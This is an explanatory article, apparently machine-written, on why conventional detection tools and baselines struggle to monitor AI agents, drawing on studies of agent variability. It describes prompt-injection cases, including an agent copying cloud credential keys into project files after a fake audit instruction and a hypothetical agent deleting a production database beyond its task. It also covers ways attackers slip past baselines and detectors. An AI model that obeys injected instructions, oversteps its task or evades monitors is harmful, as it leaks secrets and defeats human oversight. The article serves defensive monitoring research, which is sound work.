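# Why AI agents are hard to monitor with conventional detection tools

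## What do conventional monitoring tools assume about the software they watch?

Sensors on computers and networks record events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a user logging in. Monitoring tools search these records, called telemetry, for signs of an attack, a fault or a breach of policy, and alert a person to investigate when they find something suspicious. The main methods date from the 1980s and 1990s, when security teams had to watch only human users and programs whose every instruction a programmer had written in advance.

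An AI agent is software in which a language model, running in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. Programmers write the loop and the tools, but not the order in which the agent will use the tools for a given task. Conventional monitoring tools can still record much of what an agent does, but judging those records is harder because of the assumptions built into the monitoring tools.

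### An agent at work

For example, a support worker might ask an agent to summarise ticket 4187 and add a note if the company charged the customer twice.

1. The program around the model sends it the request, together with a list of tools. One reads tickets, one looks up invoices, one adds notes.
2. The model returns a tool call: a request to run one tool, with the tool's name and its arguments. Here it names the ticket reader and the number 4187.
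3. The program runs the tool and adds the result, the text of the ticket, to the model's input.
4. The model returns another tool call, this time for the customer's invoices, and the program runs that too. The loop goes on until the model returns a finished answer instead of a call.

The ordered record of all this is a trace. In this run it would show a ticket read, an invoice lookup and a note. Given the same request on another day, the model might search for the customer's earlier tickets first, or skip the invoices because the ticket already mentions a refund. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of planning, action and tool calling, and adds that larger agents have a short-term memory, a long-term data store and connections to outside services. In some designs a coordinating agent hands pieces of the task to other agents.

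Many agents connect to external tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. The agent's software requests the list of tools from the server and passes each tool's name, description and expected arguments to the model, which can then call the tools. A developer can therefore add a ticket system or a calendar to an agent without writing a new connector for each pairing of agent and tool. Whoever runs the server can change the list later.

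Prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It usually arrives in retrieved documents and tool outputs, according to *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the customer's ticket contains a line telling the reader to send the account history to an outside address. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the support worker's request, and it may act on it. If it does, the agent makes an ordinary tool call with permissions it properly holds, and the attacker has not installed a program or stolen a password.

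### From event to alert

Signature detection flags activity that matches a stored description of a known threat. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", which are characteristics of a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the description no longer matches. The method also checks one unit of activity at a time, such as a packet or a log entry, without reference to earlier ones, so it misses an attack that consists of several events if no single event is a clear sign of it.

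Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a baseline, a model of normal behaviour that the tool builds by watching the system during a training period, typically of days and sometimes weeks. In one of Scarfone and Mell's examples, the baseline records that web traffic takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth at its internet border during working hours, and the tool alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. Because this method needs no description of the attack, it can detect new kinds. It can also flag harmless work. If a monthly maintenance job moves large files but doesn't run during the training period, its next run will probably set off an alert.

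A fixed baseline also becomes inaccurate as the system changes, and somebody has to rebuild it. A baseline that adjusts continually avoids this, but an attacker who starts small and increases the malicious activity slowly enough can get it included in the baseline. Scarfone and Mell, writing in 2007 about networks of people and ordinary programs, add that anomaly detectors often produce many false alarms "especially in more diverse or dynamic environments". NIST published a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it, so the 2007 text remains the agency's final version.

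Most large organisations apply these methods through two kinds of product. One is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches processes, files and connections on a computer for signs of attack. According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, a vendor's introduction, most EDR products install a small collector on every machine, send its data to a central store and analyse the data as it arrives. (Vendors usually call the collector an "agent", which is unrelated to AI agents.) An EDR product might record that a word processor has started a command shell and that the shell has fetched a file from an unfamiliar address. If a rule describes this sequence, the product raises an alert and may also disconnect the machine from the network.

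A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from many sources and raises alerts. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from government agencies, lists EDR logs first among these sources. A SIEM can connect events that might go unnoticed separately, such as a login from a country where the company has no staff and the same account downloading a customer database ten minutes later. It must first make the logs comparable, because products may use different names for the same field, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress", and record times in different time zones. The companion guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), explains that the SIEM then applies a baseline of normal activity, along with rules and filters. Staff have to keep tuning the baseline, rules and filters as the organisation changes.

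### How to count a detector's mistakes

A true positive is an alert on a harmful case, and a false positive is an alert on a harmless one. A false negative is a harmful case that raises no alert. Suppose a detector examines 1,050 sessions, 50 of them harmful, with these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Harmless sessions | 20 false positives | 980 true negatives | 1,000 |

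Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, a third of these alerts are wrong, and the proportion would be higher if harmful cases were rarer.

Scarfone and Mell point out that reducing either false positives or missed attacks usually increases the other. Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and accept more false positives, which analysts then have to sort through. But when there are too many false positives, staff develop what *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* calls "alert fatigue", and they miss real incidents or respond to them late.

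### Where baselines came from

Dorothy Denning gave anomaly detection its classic form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that someone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally, so a monitor can find break-ins by looking for abnormal use. The monitor builds statistical profiles of normal activity from the system's audit records and reports behaviour that strays too far from them. From the start, the method was meant for monitoring people. Because a person's behaviour varies over time, the systems built on this idea adjusted each user's profile gradually and flagged abrupt changes.

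Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, turned from users to programs. They chose programs that run with full administrative rights on Unix computers, because these can do the most damage and also have a limited, fairly stable range of behaviour. The raw material was the system call, the request that a program makes to the operating system when it needs, for example, to open a file. Their method records which calls follow which within a short window. In their own worked example, a normal run produces eight calls:

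open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call "mmap" places a file or other data in memory; "getrlimit" asks how much of some resource the program may use.) The tool slides a window along the list and notes, for each call, what came one, two and three places later. The result is the baseline:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
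| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | (none) |

Suppose the fourth call in a new run is "open" instead of "mmap". The tool checks every pair in the new run against the table and finds four mismatches. The first is an "open" three places after an "open", where the baseline allows only "mmap" or "close". The others are an "open" two places after a "read", an "open" directly after an "open", and a "getrlimit" two places after an "open". For a run of *L* calls and a window that looks *k* places ahead, there are *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs to check, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%. An operator would set a threshold and raise an alert above it, although Forrest and colleagues only reported the rates.

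The researchers tested this on sendmail, a mail program with varied behaviour and several documented weaknesses. They sent it 112 artificial messages covering as many normal variations as they could think of, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The resulting baseline had only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls or so. When they compared other common programs with sendmail's baseline, using windows of six calls, the mismatch rates were roughly 5 to 32%.

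The results on attacks were good but uneven. With windows of eleven calls, one attack on sendmail produced a mismatch rate of 5.2%, and four runs of a second attack produced between 1.7% and 5.3%. A third, which abused an old mail alias to write files, reached only 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other, produced 2.3%, so no single threshold could have caught every attack without also flagging the forwarding loop. Forrest and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected to miss two kinds of intrusion in which the privileged program itself behaves normally: an intruder grabbing a file just before a program restricts access to it, and an intruder using somebody else's account.

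### Three things the tools take for granted

The sendmail experiment shows that normal behaviour must repeat closely enough for a tool to learn a baseline from it, though it need not repeat perfectly. Forrest and colleagues thought it likely that any given run of a program would produce a complete sequence of system calls that nobody had seen before. The order of calls over short stretches stayed the same, which they explained by noting that "the code of most programs is static" and that each system call sits at a fixed place in that code. Branches in the program rearrange the stretches without changing much inside them. They also noted that the method would fail if every possible sequence of six calls turned up in normal use, because no sequence could then count as an anomaly. The baseline must therefore be small relative to the range of possible behaviour, and sendmail's covered about 0.00005%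 of the possible patterns.

Some recent writing on agents states the assumption more strongly. Tran and colleagues, who argue for a new security architecture, describe traditional defences as relying on "deterministic entities, static permissions, and predictable interactions". That is a fair account of access control, where a system checks an identity and then allows whatever that identity's fixed permissions cover, but it is too strong for anomaly detection. Security teams have long used baselines to monitor employees who change projects, travel and work odd hours, and the tools still work, though they raise false alarms. Whether they can work for agents depends on how widely agents' behaviour varies, and whether any of it stays as regular as the short sequences of calls did in sendmail.

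Conventional tools also assume that an event carries enough information to judge whether it is suspicious. Signatures depend entirely on this assumption. The system-call baseline also depends on it, but less obviously, because it ignores the arguments of each call and treats opening a scratch file and opening the password file as the same "open" call. This works when a break-in changes the order of calls, as many do. Some tools also use context. Scarfone and Mell describe monitors that track the state of a session and treat a file-transfer command as suspicious before the user has logged in and harmless afterwards. Such a monitor can work out from earlier events in the session whether the user has logged in, but the user's reason for wanting the file may not appear in any log.

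Attackers were exploiting that gap before AI agents were in use. Security staff call it "living off the land" when an intruder uses the legitimate tools already on a machine. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* describes such activity as difficult to identify and often successful. The recommended response is to combine logs, baselines of user behaviour and external threat intelligence, so that the security team has enough context to judge an ambiguous event.

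The remaining assumption is that the system has known parts and that those parts have owners. Forrest and colleagues built a separate baseline for each program and tied it to the software version, the configuration and the habits of the site. They made no provision for a program's normal behaviour to change over time. A SIEM also needs a list of the system's parts. In an example from the SIEM guidance, an organisation that collects logs from 10 of the 12 servers that manage its accounts has a blind spot over the other two. The same guidance advises that security teams should have the authority to ask users about their behaviour on the network. Many investigations presumably end with an analyst asking a colleague whether they downloaded four thousand files last night. This works only if the account in the alert belongs to somebody who knows what happened.

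No large organisation meets this condition fully. Inventories go out of date, and staff leave without handing over the services they ran. Still, the parts of a conventional system change mostly when somebody installs, upgrades or reconfigures something, and a security team can rebuild its baselines afterwards.

All three assumptions hold less well for AI agents. An agent may do the same task differently each time, so a baseline has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal. The same tool call with the same arguments may be right in one task and harmful in another, and the difference often depends on a request or document that the monitor never receives. An agent's tools, credentials and helper agents can also change during a run, so a security team's understanding of the system may be out of date before the run ends.

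## How much does an agent's behaviour vary when the task stays the same?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. An agent's tool calls are also made of tokens, so anything that changes which tokens are picked can change what the agent does.

### Where the variation comes from

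Most services pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the weighting. At 1.0 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Zero should therefore make a model repeatable, but operators can't always choose it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The setting can also fail to have the expected effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro at 0.7 through a cloud service, and over 99% of runs produced identical actions. The model only became variable after Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

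Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can differ between runs because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain a vast number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so one user's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

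The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for the variation and offers a deterministic mode for the SGLang serving software. A company can switch on such a mode if it runs its own models, but otherwise it depends on the model provider to do so.

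An agent's behaviour also varies because its tools can return different results each time. A ticket may have gained a comment since yesterday, or a search service may time out. Ordinary programs face changing inputs too, but a programmer has written the branches that handle them. An agent may instead respond to a timeout by trying a tool it has never used for this task.

Finally, the provider may release a new version of the model, or the operator may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Either change shifts the agent's behaviour in every later run, so it causes a different problem for a baseline than run-to-run variation does.

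### How one early difference spreads

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different token can change those that follow. The effect is stronger in an agent, because a different tool call also returns a different result, which becomes part of the input for the agent's next step.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, followed this process in 60,000 runs. They gave 500 real software bugs and feature requests to three openly available models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each inside two different agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. One task was to let programs loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the Django web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with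 "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory around it and saw more of the code. The first run inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second solved the task.

Early splits like this were normal. For DeepSWE-preview in one of the agent programs, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 with temperature 1.0 and at token 56 with temperature zero, both within the first 1% of the run. Outcomes varied too. In the other agent program, at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Temperature zero delayed the splits but did not make success rates steadier.

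Most of these differences don't matter for monitoring, though. "Let me search" and "let me check" could easily have led to the same tool call, and the trace would then have looked the same from outside. The variation that matters for a baseline is in the tool calls.

### Stable tools, unstable arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by running each of 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models, for 1,140 traces in all. Some tasks were precise, such as scheduling a half-hour design review with Bob at a stated time. Four were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The ten tools, including contacts, email, calendar and a calculator, were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan set the temperature to 1.0, the default at most providers.

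The first measure, tool sequence similarity, ignores arguments and compares only the names of the tools in order. It uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. For two runs *a* and *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − edit distance(*a*, *b*) / length of the longer sequence

The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs. With *N* runs there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten runs give 45. A score of 1 means every run used the same tools in the same order.

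The second measure, argument consistency, lines up two runs step by step and compares the arguments of each call:

consistency at one step = argument values that both calls share / all distinct argument values in the two calls

Yagubyan averages this over all pairs of runs and all steps that both runs reach. Suppose two runs both email Alice but word the message differently. The two calls contain three distinct values, one recipient and two message texts, and share only the recipient, so the step scores 1/3. If the runs call different tools at a step, it scores zero, so this measure also reflects some of the variation in sequence.

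| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct sequences in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.69 | |

The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. Their final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

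Agents behaved less consistently when requests were vague. Argument consistency was 0.52 on the ambiguous tasks against 0.72 on the others, and sequence similarity was 0.79 against 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions improve consistency more than a change of model does. That is plausible for arguments, where the differences between models were not statistically significant, but the conclusion rests on four ambiguous tasks. The choice of model did matter for sequences, where Llama was clearly less consistent than the rest.

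Yagubyan also scored every trace for correctness and split the combinations of model and task at the median similarity. The more consistent half got 90.2% right and the less consistent half 61.2%. Argument consistency had no significant link with correctness, so Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

Both findings call for caution. A trace counted as correct only if it included the required tools, so a model that sometimes skipped one would score lower on both similarity and correctness. Hard tasks probably also make runs both more varied and more likely to fail. Mehta found a similar link on a different set of tasks. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of distinct sequences and accuracy vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B (−0.16 each) and remained substantial only for Gemini 3 Pro (−0.49). The comparison is also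 between groups of ten runs, so it doesn't show that the run that differs from the others in its group is the one that fails, which is what a monitor would need.

"Benign" here means that the study had no attacker. When arguments are compared, an agent that sends a message meant for Alice word for word to a stranger's address scores 1/3 against the normal run, the same as an agent that rewords the message and sends it to Alice.

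### What a baseline does with a shorter route

Take three traces of one task:

1. search, read, email
2. search, read, email
3. search, email

The first two sequences are identical, so their similarity is 1. Turning either of them into the third takes one deletion, and the longer sequence has three calls, so each of those pairs has a similarity of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The mean is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.78, which is lower than the average in Yagubyan's study.

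Suppose a monitoring tool builds its baseline from the first two traces by recording which action follows which, as the 1996 sendmail experiment did with system calls. The baseline contains "read" after "search" and "email" after "read". In the third trace, "email" comes directly after "search", which never happened in training. That is the only pair to check, so the mismatch rate is 100%, far above anything the sendmail attacks produced. The agent may have skipped opening the document because the search results already showed all of it, or it may have emailed a summary of something it never read, and the sequence would be the same either way.

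The operator could add the third trace to the baseline, but then any email sent straight after a search would count as normal, including one that an attacker prompted through text in the search results. Alternatively, the operator could keep the baseline and accept any run whose similarity to it is at least 2/3. But "search, read, delete" also scores 2/3, because it differs from the baseline by one replacement. "Search, read, email, email" scores 3/4, so a run that does the job properly and then sends a copy to an outsider looks more normal than the harmless shortcut. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because one extra call added to a run of twenty lowers the similarity only to 20/21, or about 0.95.

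More training runs would help, though perhaps not quickly. If an agent takes a harmless route in one run out of twenty, the chance that ten training runs all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. If they do miss it, a tool monitoring a thousand runs a day would raise about fifty false alarms a day over that route alone. An agent that makes three tool calls per task would need a thousand runs to produce 3,000 calls, the point at which the sendmail baseline had almost stopped growing.

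### Is it enough to check the first two calls?

Yagubyan proposes a lightweight monitor that compares the first two tool calls of every new run with a reference sequence for that type of task and flags any departure. The argument for it is that when two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan restates this as capturing 60% of all behavioural variance.

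This reads too much into the figure, which records only when runs first diverge. Each divergence counts once, whether the runs then differ in one call or in everything that follows. The tasks were also short, averaging 1.9 calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones. Even if first divergences were spread evenly over three steps, two thirds of them would fall in the first two.

The result doesn't carry over well to newer models either. Mehta gave 200 questions that require facts from several documents to four models, ten times each, at temperature 0.7. Llama 3.1 70B had split by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on only 4 to 6%. Whether runs agreed at the second step also said little about whether the final answer would be right. As a predictor it reached an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60 depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks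 a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

The bigger problem for security is that none of the agents in Yagubyan's study were under attack. All the divergences were between ordinary runs, so the 60% doesn't estimate the share of attacks the monitor would catch. Harmful divergences probably come later, because with prompt injection the agent usually has to make at least one call before it reads the malicious text. A support agent might read a ticket, look up the invoices and only then open the attachment containing the attacker's instruction, after the monitor has already approved the run.

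### Newer models and longer tasks

Mehta's study found some progress with newer models, and also that much depends on the length of the task. Besides the 200 questions, Mehta gave the four models 50 coding tasks, five times each, with free use of a command line. Variation in step count here means the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Distinct sequences in 10 runs (questions) | Mean steps (coding) | Variation in step count (coding) |
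|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

On the questions, which took around five steps, the step count varied by 8.2% for Claude and 22.1% for Llama. On coding tasks it varied two to three times as much. The models ranked in the same order for consistency on both, which suggests that consistency is partly a trait of the model. But even for the most consistent model, a typical coding run might be nine steps longer or shorter than average, and a rule on run length would have to allow for that.

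Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from spring 2026. They ran each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Using the same edit distance as Yagubyan, they found that agents took fairly consistent types of action from run to run, but in a much less consistent order. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones. The researchers suggest this is because more capable models know more ways to solve a problem. If that's right, better models won't remove this inconsistency for security teams, and may make it worse.

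### The case for a baseline per task

Baselines may still work for some agents. An agent that processes refunds all day, with clear instructions and five tools, behaves much more like sendmail than like a coding assistant. In Yagubyan's scheduling tasks, the similarity was 0.91, with an average of 1.6 distinct sequences in ten runs. In a small test of 20 questions at temperature zero, Mehta found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro used a single sequence in all five runs. A baseline for each such task could be narrow enough to be useful. If it checked which tools an agent uses but ignored their order, it would also avoid some of the variation that Rabanser and colleagues found.

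*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) offers some support. Zavrak trained detectors on 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had altered the arguments of tool calls, the results, or both. One version used only the names of the tools, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response. Its AUROC was 0.898 when the test sessions came from tasks that also appeared in training, and 0.640 when the tasks were new. Zavrak treats the higher figure as an artefact because the detector had memorised which tools belong to which task. That is the right view of a detector meant for any task, but a detector that had memorised its tasks might suit a company whose agents do the same eighty jobs every day.

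The company would have a harder time than Zavrak did, however. Zavrak's detector learned from labelled attacks on the same tasks. Few security teams have such examples, and a baseline learns only from normal runs. The attacked sessions also all came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight.

Detectors that also read the arguments and responses did much better on new tasks, with AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.98. As one would expect from Yagubyan's figures, they were weak when the attacker changed only the arguments. One detector caught 37% of 57 such sessions, compared with 87% when both arguments and results were false. Zavrak's explanation is that swapping one file path or identifier for another may fall within normal variation.

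Other groups have built similar anomaly detectors for agents. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a company can collect at a network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. According to Zavrak, it scores above 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but needs labelled templates for each scenario, which is close to needing a separate baseline for each task. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks, and reports that older methods, which look for statistical outliers without labels, missed differences in meaning. For *TrajAD* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on good runs and deliberately spoiled ones, after general-purpose models had struggled to tell them apart. These results are encouraging, but artificial faults are probably easier to separate from normal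 variation than real incidents are. Zavrak also cites a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces that had a false-positive rate of 66.7%.

### When an update moves the baseline

A task baseline is valid only for the agent that produced it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agent drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its original behaviour, and describes a proposed index of drift that includes the order in which the agent uses its tools. An update can change behaviour much more abruptly, and replacing the model is an extreme case. In Mehta's coding results, the average run took about 10 steps with GPT-5 and 53 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same agent program and on the same tasks. If a team switched from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost every run would immediately look anomalous against the old baseline.

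An ordinary update within one family of models presumably changes an agent's behaviour less, but it is unclear how much less because none of these studies compared tool calls before and after an update. Indirect evidence suggests that even trivial prompt edits can matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning produced a median spread of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy across the tasks tested. This result covers accuracy, not tool calls, but a model that succeeds on different tasks has probably also acted differently.

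Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations retest their agents at intervals and assess how any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding program would affect reliability before making it. This is sensible but takes a fair amount of work. Repeating Yagubyan's protocol for 19 tasks takes 190 runs per change, or 570 with the 30 runs per task that Yagubyan recommends for future studies. The team also has to know about a change in advance to test it. If a provider updates a hosted model without notice, the first sign may be a surge of alerts, and an analyst who has attributed dozens of them to the update may well do the same with one caused by an attack. A self-adjusting baseline would avoid the surge, but an attacker could shift it gradually.

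### Why a rerun may not reproduce the failure

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure with the same input to find the cause. This may not work with an agent. If someone had investigated the broken Django run by starting the task again, they might well have got the successful second run and concluded that nothing was wrong.

If a failure occurs in a share *f* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in one run in twenty, ten reruns give a 40% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance takes 59. The "New York City" answer in the Feynman test appeared 8 times in 1,000, at temperature zero and without tools, so an investigator would need about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures hold only if nothing has changed since the incident, but somebody may have edited the ticket, removed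 the malicious web page or updated the model. Unless the investigator replaces the tools with harmless copies, each rerun may also send another email or issue another refund.

Some failures do repeat across runs. In Mehta's question-answering tests, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it took the same one or two routes nearly every time, compared with 25% of Llama's. Rerunning the task is a reasonable way to study these errors, but they complicate monitoring because a baseline learned from those runs would include the mistake as normal behaviour.

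For everything else, the investigator needs the original trace, including the full input to the model, each tool call and its arguments, and what each tool returned. The trace can show that the agent searched a single file and patched the wrong line, even if it would never do so again. The investigator can also test an explanation by feeding the recorded tool results back to the model, but only until the model makes a call that the original run didn't, because the trace has no result for that call. Deterministic serving would remove this obstacle if the investigator had the same model version, settings and software, and the complete input. Replaying an incident would therefore still require someone to have kept the trace.

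## Why can the same action be harmless in one session and harmful in another?

Even if an agent made the same tool calls in every run, a monitor couldn't always tell whether they were harmful. The calls may carry out the user's request in one session and a stranger's instruction in another, and the monitor may record identical events in both.

### Two deployments

Suppose a company will announce new prices on Friday, and the new web page is ready except for a layout fault. The company has an agent that can edit the site's files and deploy them, which means copying them to the cloud service that hosts the public site. To deploy the files, the agent runs a program that reads the keys to the company's cloud account from a credential file.

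In session A, an employee asks the agent on Friday to fix the layout and deploy the site. In session B, the employee asks on Tuesday for only the fix. In both sessions, the agent looks up the fault on a public help site and finds a page that ends with an instruction to deploy the site after the fix. In session B, the agent follows that instruction, and customers and competitors see the prices three days early.

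| Type of event | Session A: the user asked for a deployment | Session B: only the web page did |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Agent connects to the help site | Agent connects to the help site |
| File | Agent edits the layout file | Agent edits the layout file |
| Process | Agent starts the deployment program | Agent starts the deployment program |
| File | Program reads the credential file | Program reads the credential file |
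| Network | Program sends 40 MB to the cloud service | Program sends 40 MB to the cloud service |

The dates differ, but a monitor has no reason to find Tuesdays suspicious.

The instruction on the help page could be honest advice that is wrong in this case, or an attacker could have planted it. An attacker would probably want the keys more than an early look at the prices. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a run of this kind with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent's task was to remove insecure cryptographic code from a project, but the output of its first command contained a fake audit requirement. The agent read the cloud credential file and copied the keys into one of the project's tracked files before returning to its task. A monitor might have detected the copying, but reading the credential file looked the same as it does in any deployment.

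The semantic gap is the distance between the low-level events a monitor records and the purpose behind them. It is an old problem in computer security, but agents make it wider. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that the intent behind conventional software is in its source code, while an agent's intent comes from ordinary language that the model interprets during the run. An analyst can find out why a backup program reads every file on a computer by checking its code or manual, but to explain the same behavior in an agent, the analyst needs that session's request and whatever the model has read since.

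Monitoring at a higher level helps to some extent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks makes little sense, because a click may open a help page or confirm a payment. One system the paper describes, ceLLMate, instead applies its rules to the browser's requests to websites, where these two actions are easy to tell apart. But a request to deploy the price page would still look the same in both sessions.

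### What the monitor would need to know

| Missing fact | Session A | Session B | Kind of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Fix the layout and deploy | Fix the layout | Intent |
| Source of the instruction to deploy | The user, as well as the web page | The web page | Provenance |
| Permitted recipients of the prices | Anyone | Staff only | Norms |
| Company policy on releases | Requires approval, which the sales director has given | Requires approval, which nobody has given | Norms |

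Intent is what the user asked for, provenance is where an instruction or piece of data came from, and norms are what is allowed in the situation.

Whether an action is harmful often depends on the intent behind it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, where appropriateness can depend on whether the aim is to erase sensitive messages or clear out the trash. But few requests list every step. If a user asks for a summary of a bug report and the agent finds that the bug depends on another one, Christodorescu and colleagues point out that summarising both gives a more complete answer. A monitor that flagged everything the user hadn't explicitly asked for would flag the second summary. Similarly, the request in session B doesn't clearly rule out deploying the website, because that is a natural next step after fixing it.

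Agents can also take unauthorised steps while pursuing the goal they were given. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, imagine an agent that is asked to free up disk space and deletes the production database, which the task didn't authorise. The monitor therefore has to judge both whether the agent is pursuing the right goal and whether each action is a reasonable way to pursue it.

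The source of an instruction matters because agents are often supposed to follow instructions they find while working, such as a tool's documentation. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference between a harmful injection and a useful change of plan depends on where the new instruction came from and how much it changes. The wording may not distinguish them, since a project might configure its own agent to skip an issue, and an outsider might attack the same agent by telling it to skip a security check. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched roughly 145 million items on the code-sharing site GitHub for text invisible to human readers but addressed to AI agents. They confirmed 2,281 cases in issues, code submissions and comments. Only 43 of these were attacks on somebody else's agent, while about two thirds were notes that projects used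 to coordinate their own agents.

Nakibly and Babo also searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they set aside text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives, a precision of about 6%. Some came from security researchers quoting attacks, and others were ordinary English such as "new instructions". An outsider can also imitate the notes a project leaves for its own agents, so a monitor needs a reliable record of who wrote each text.

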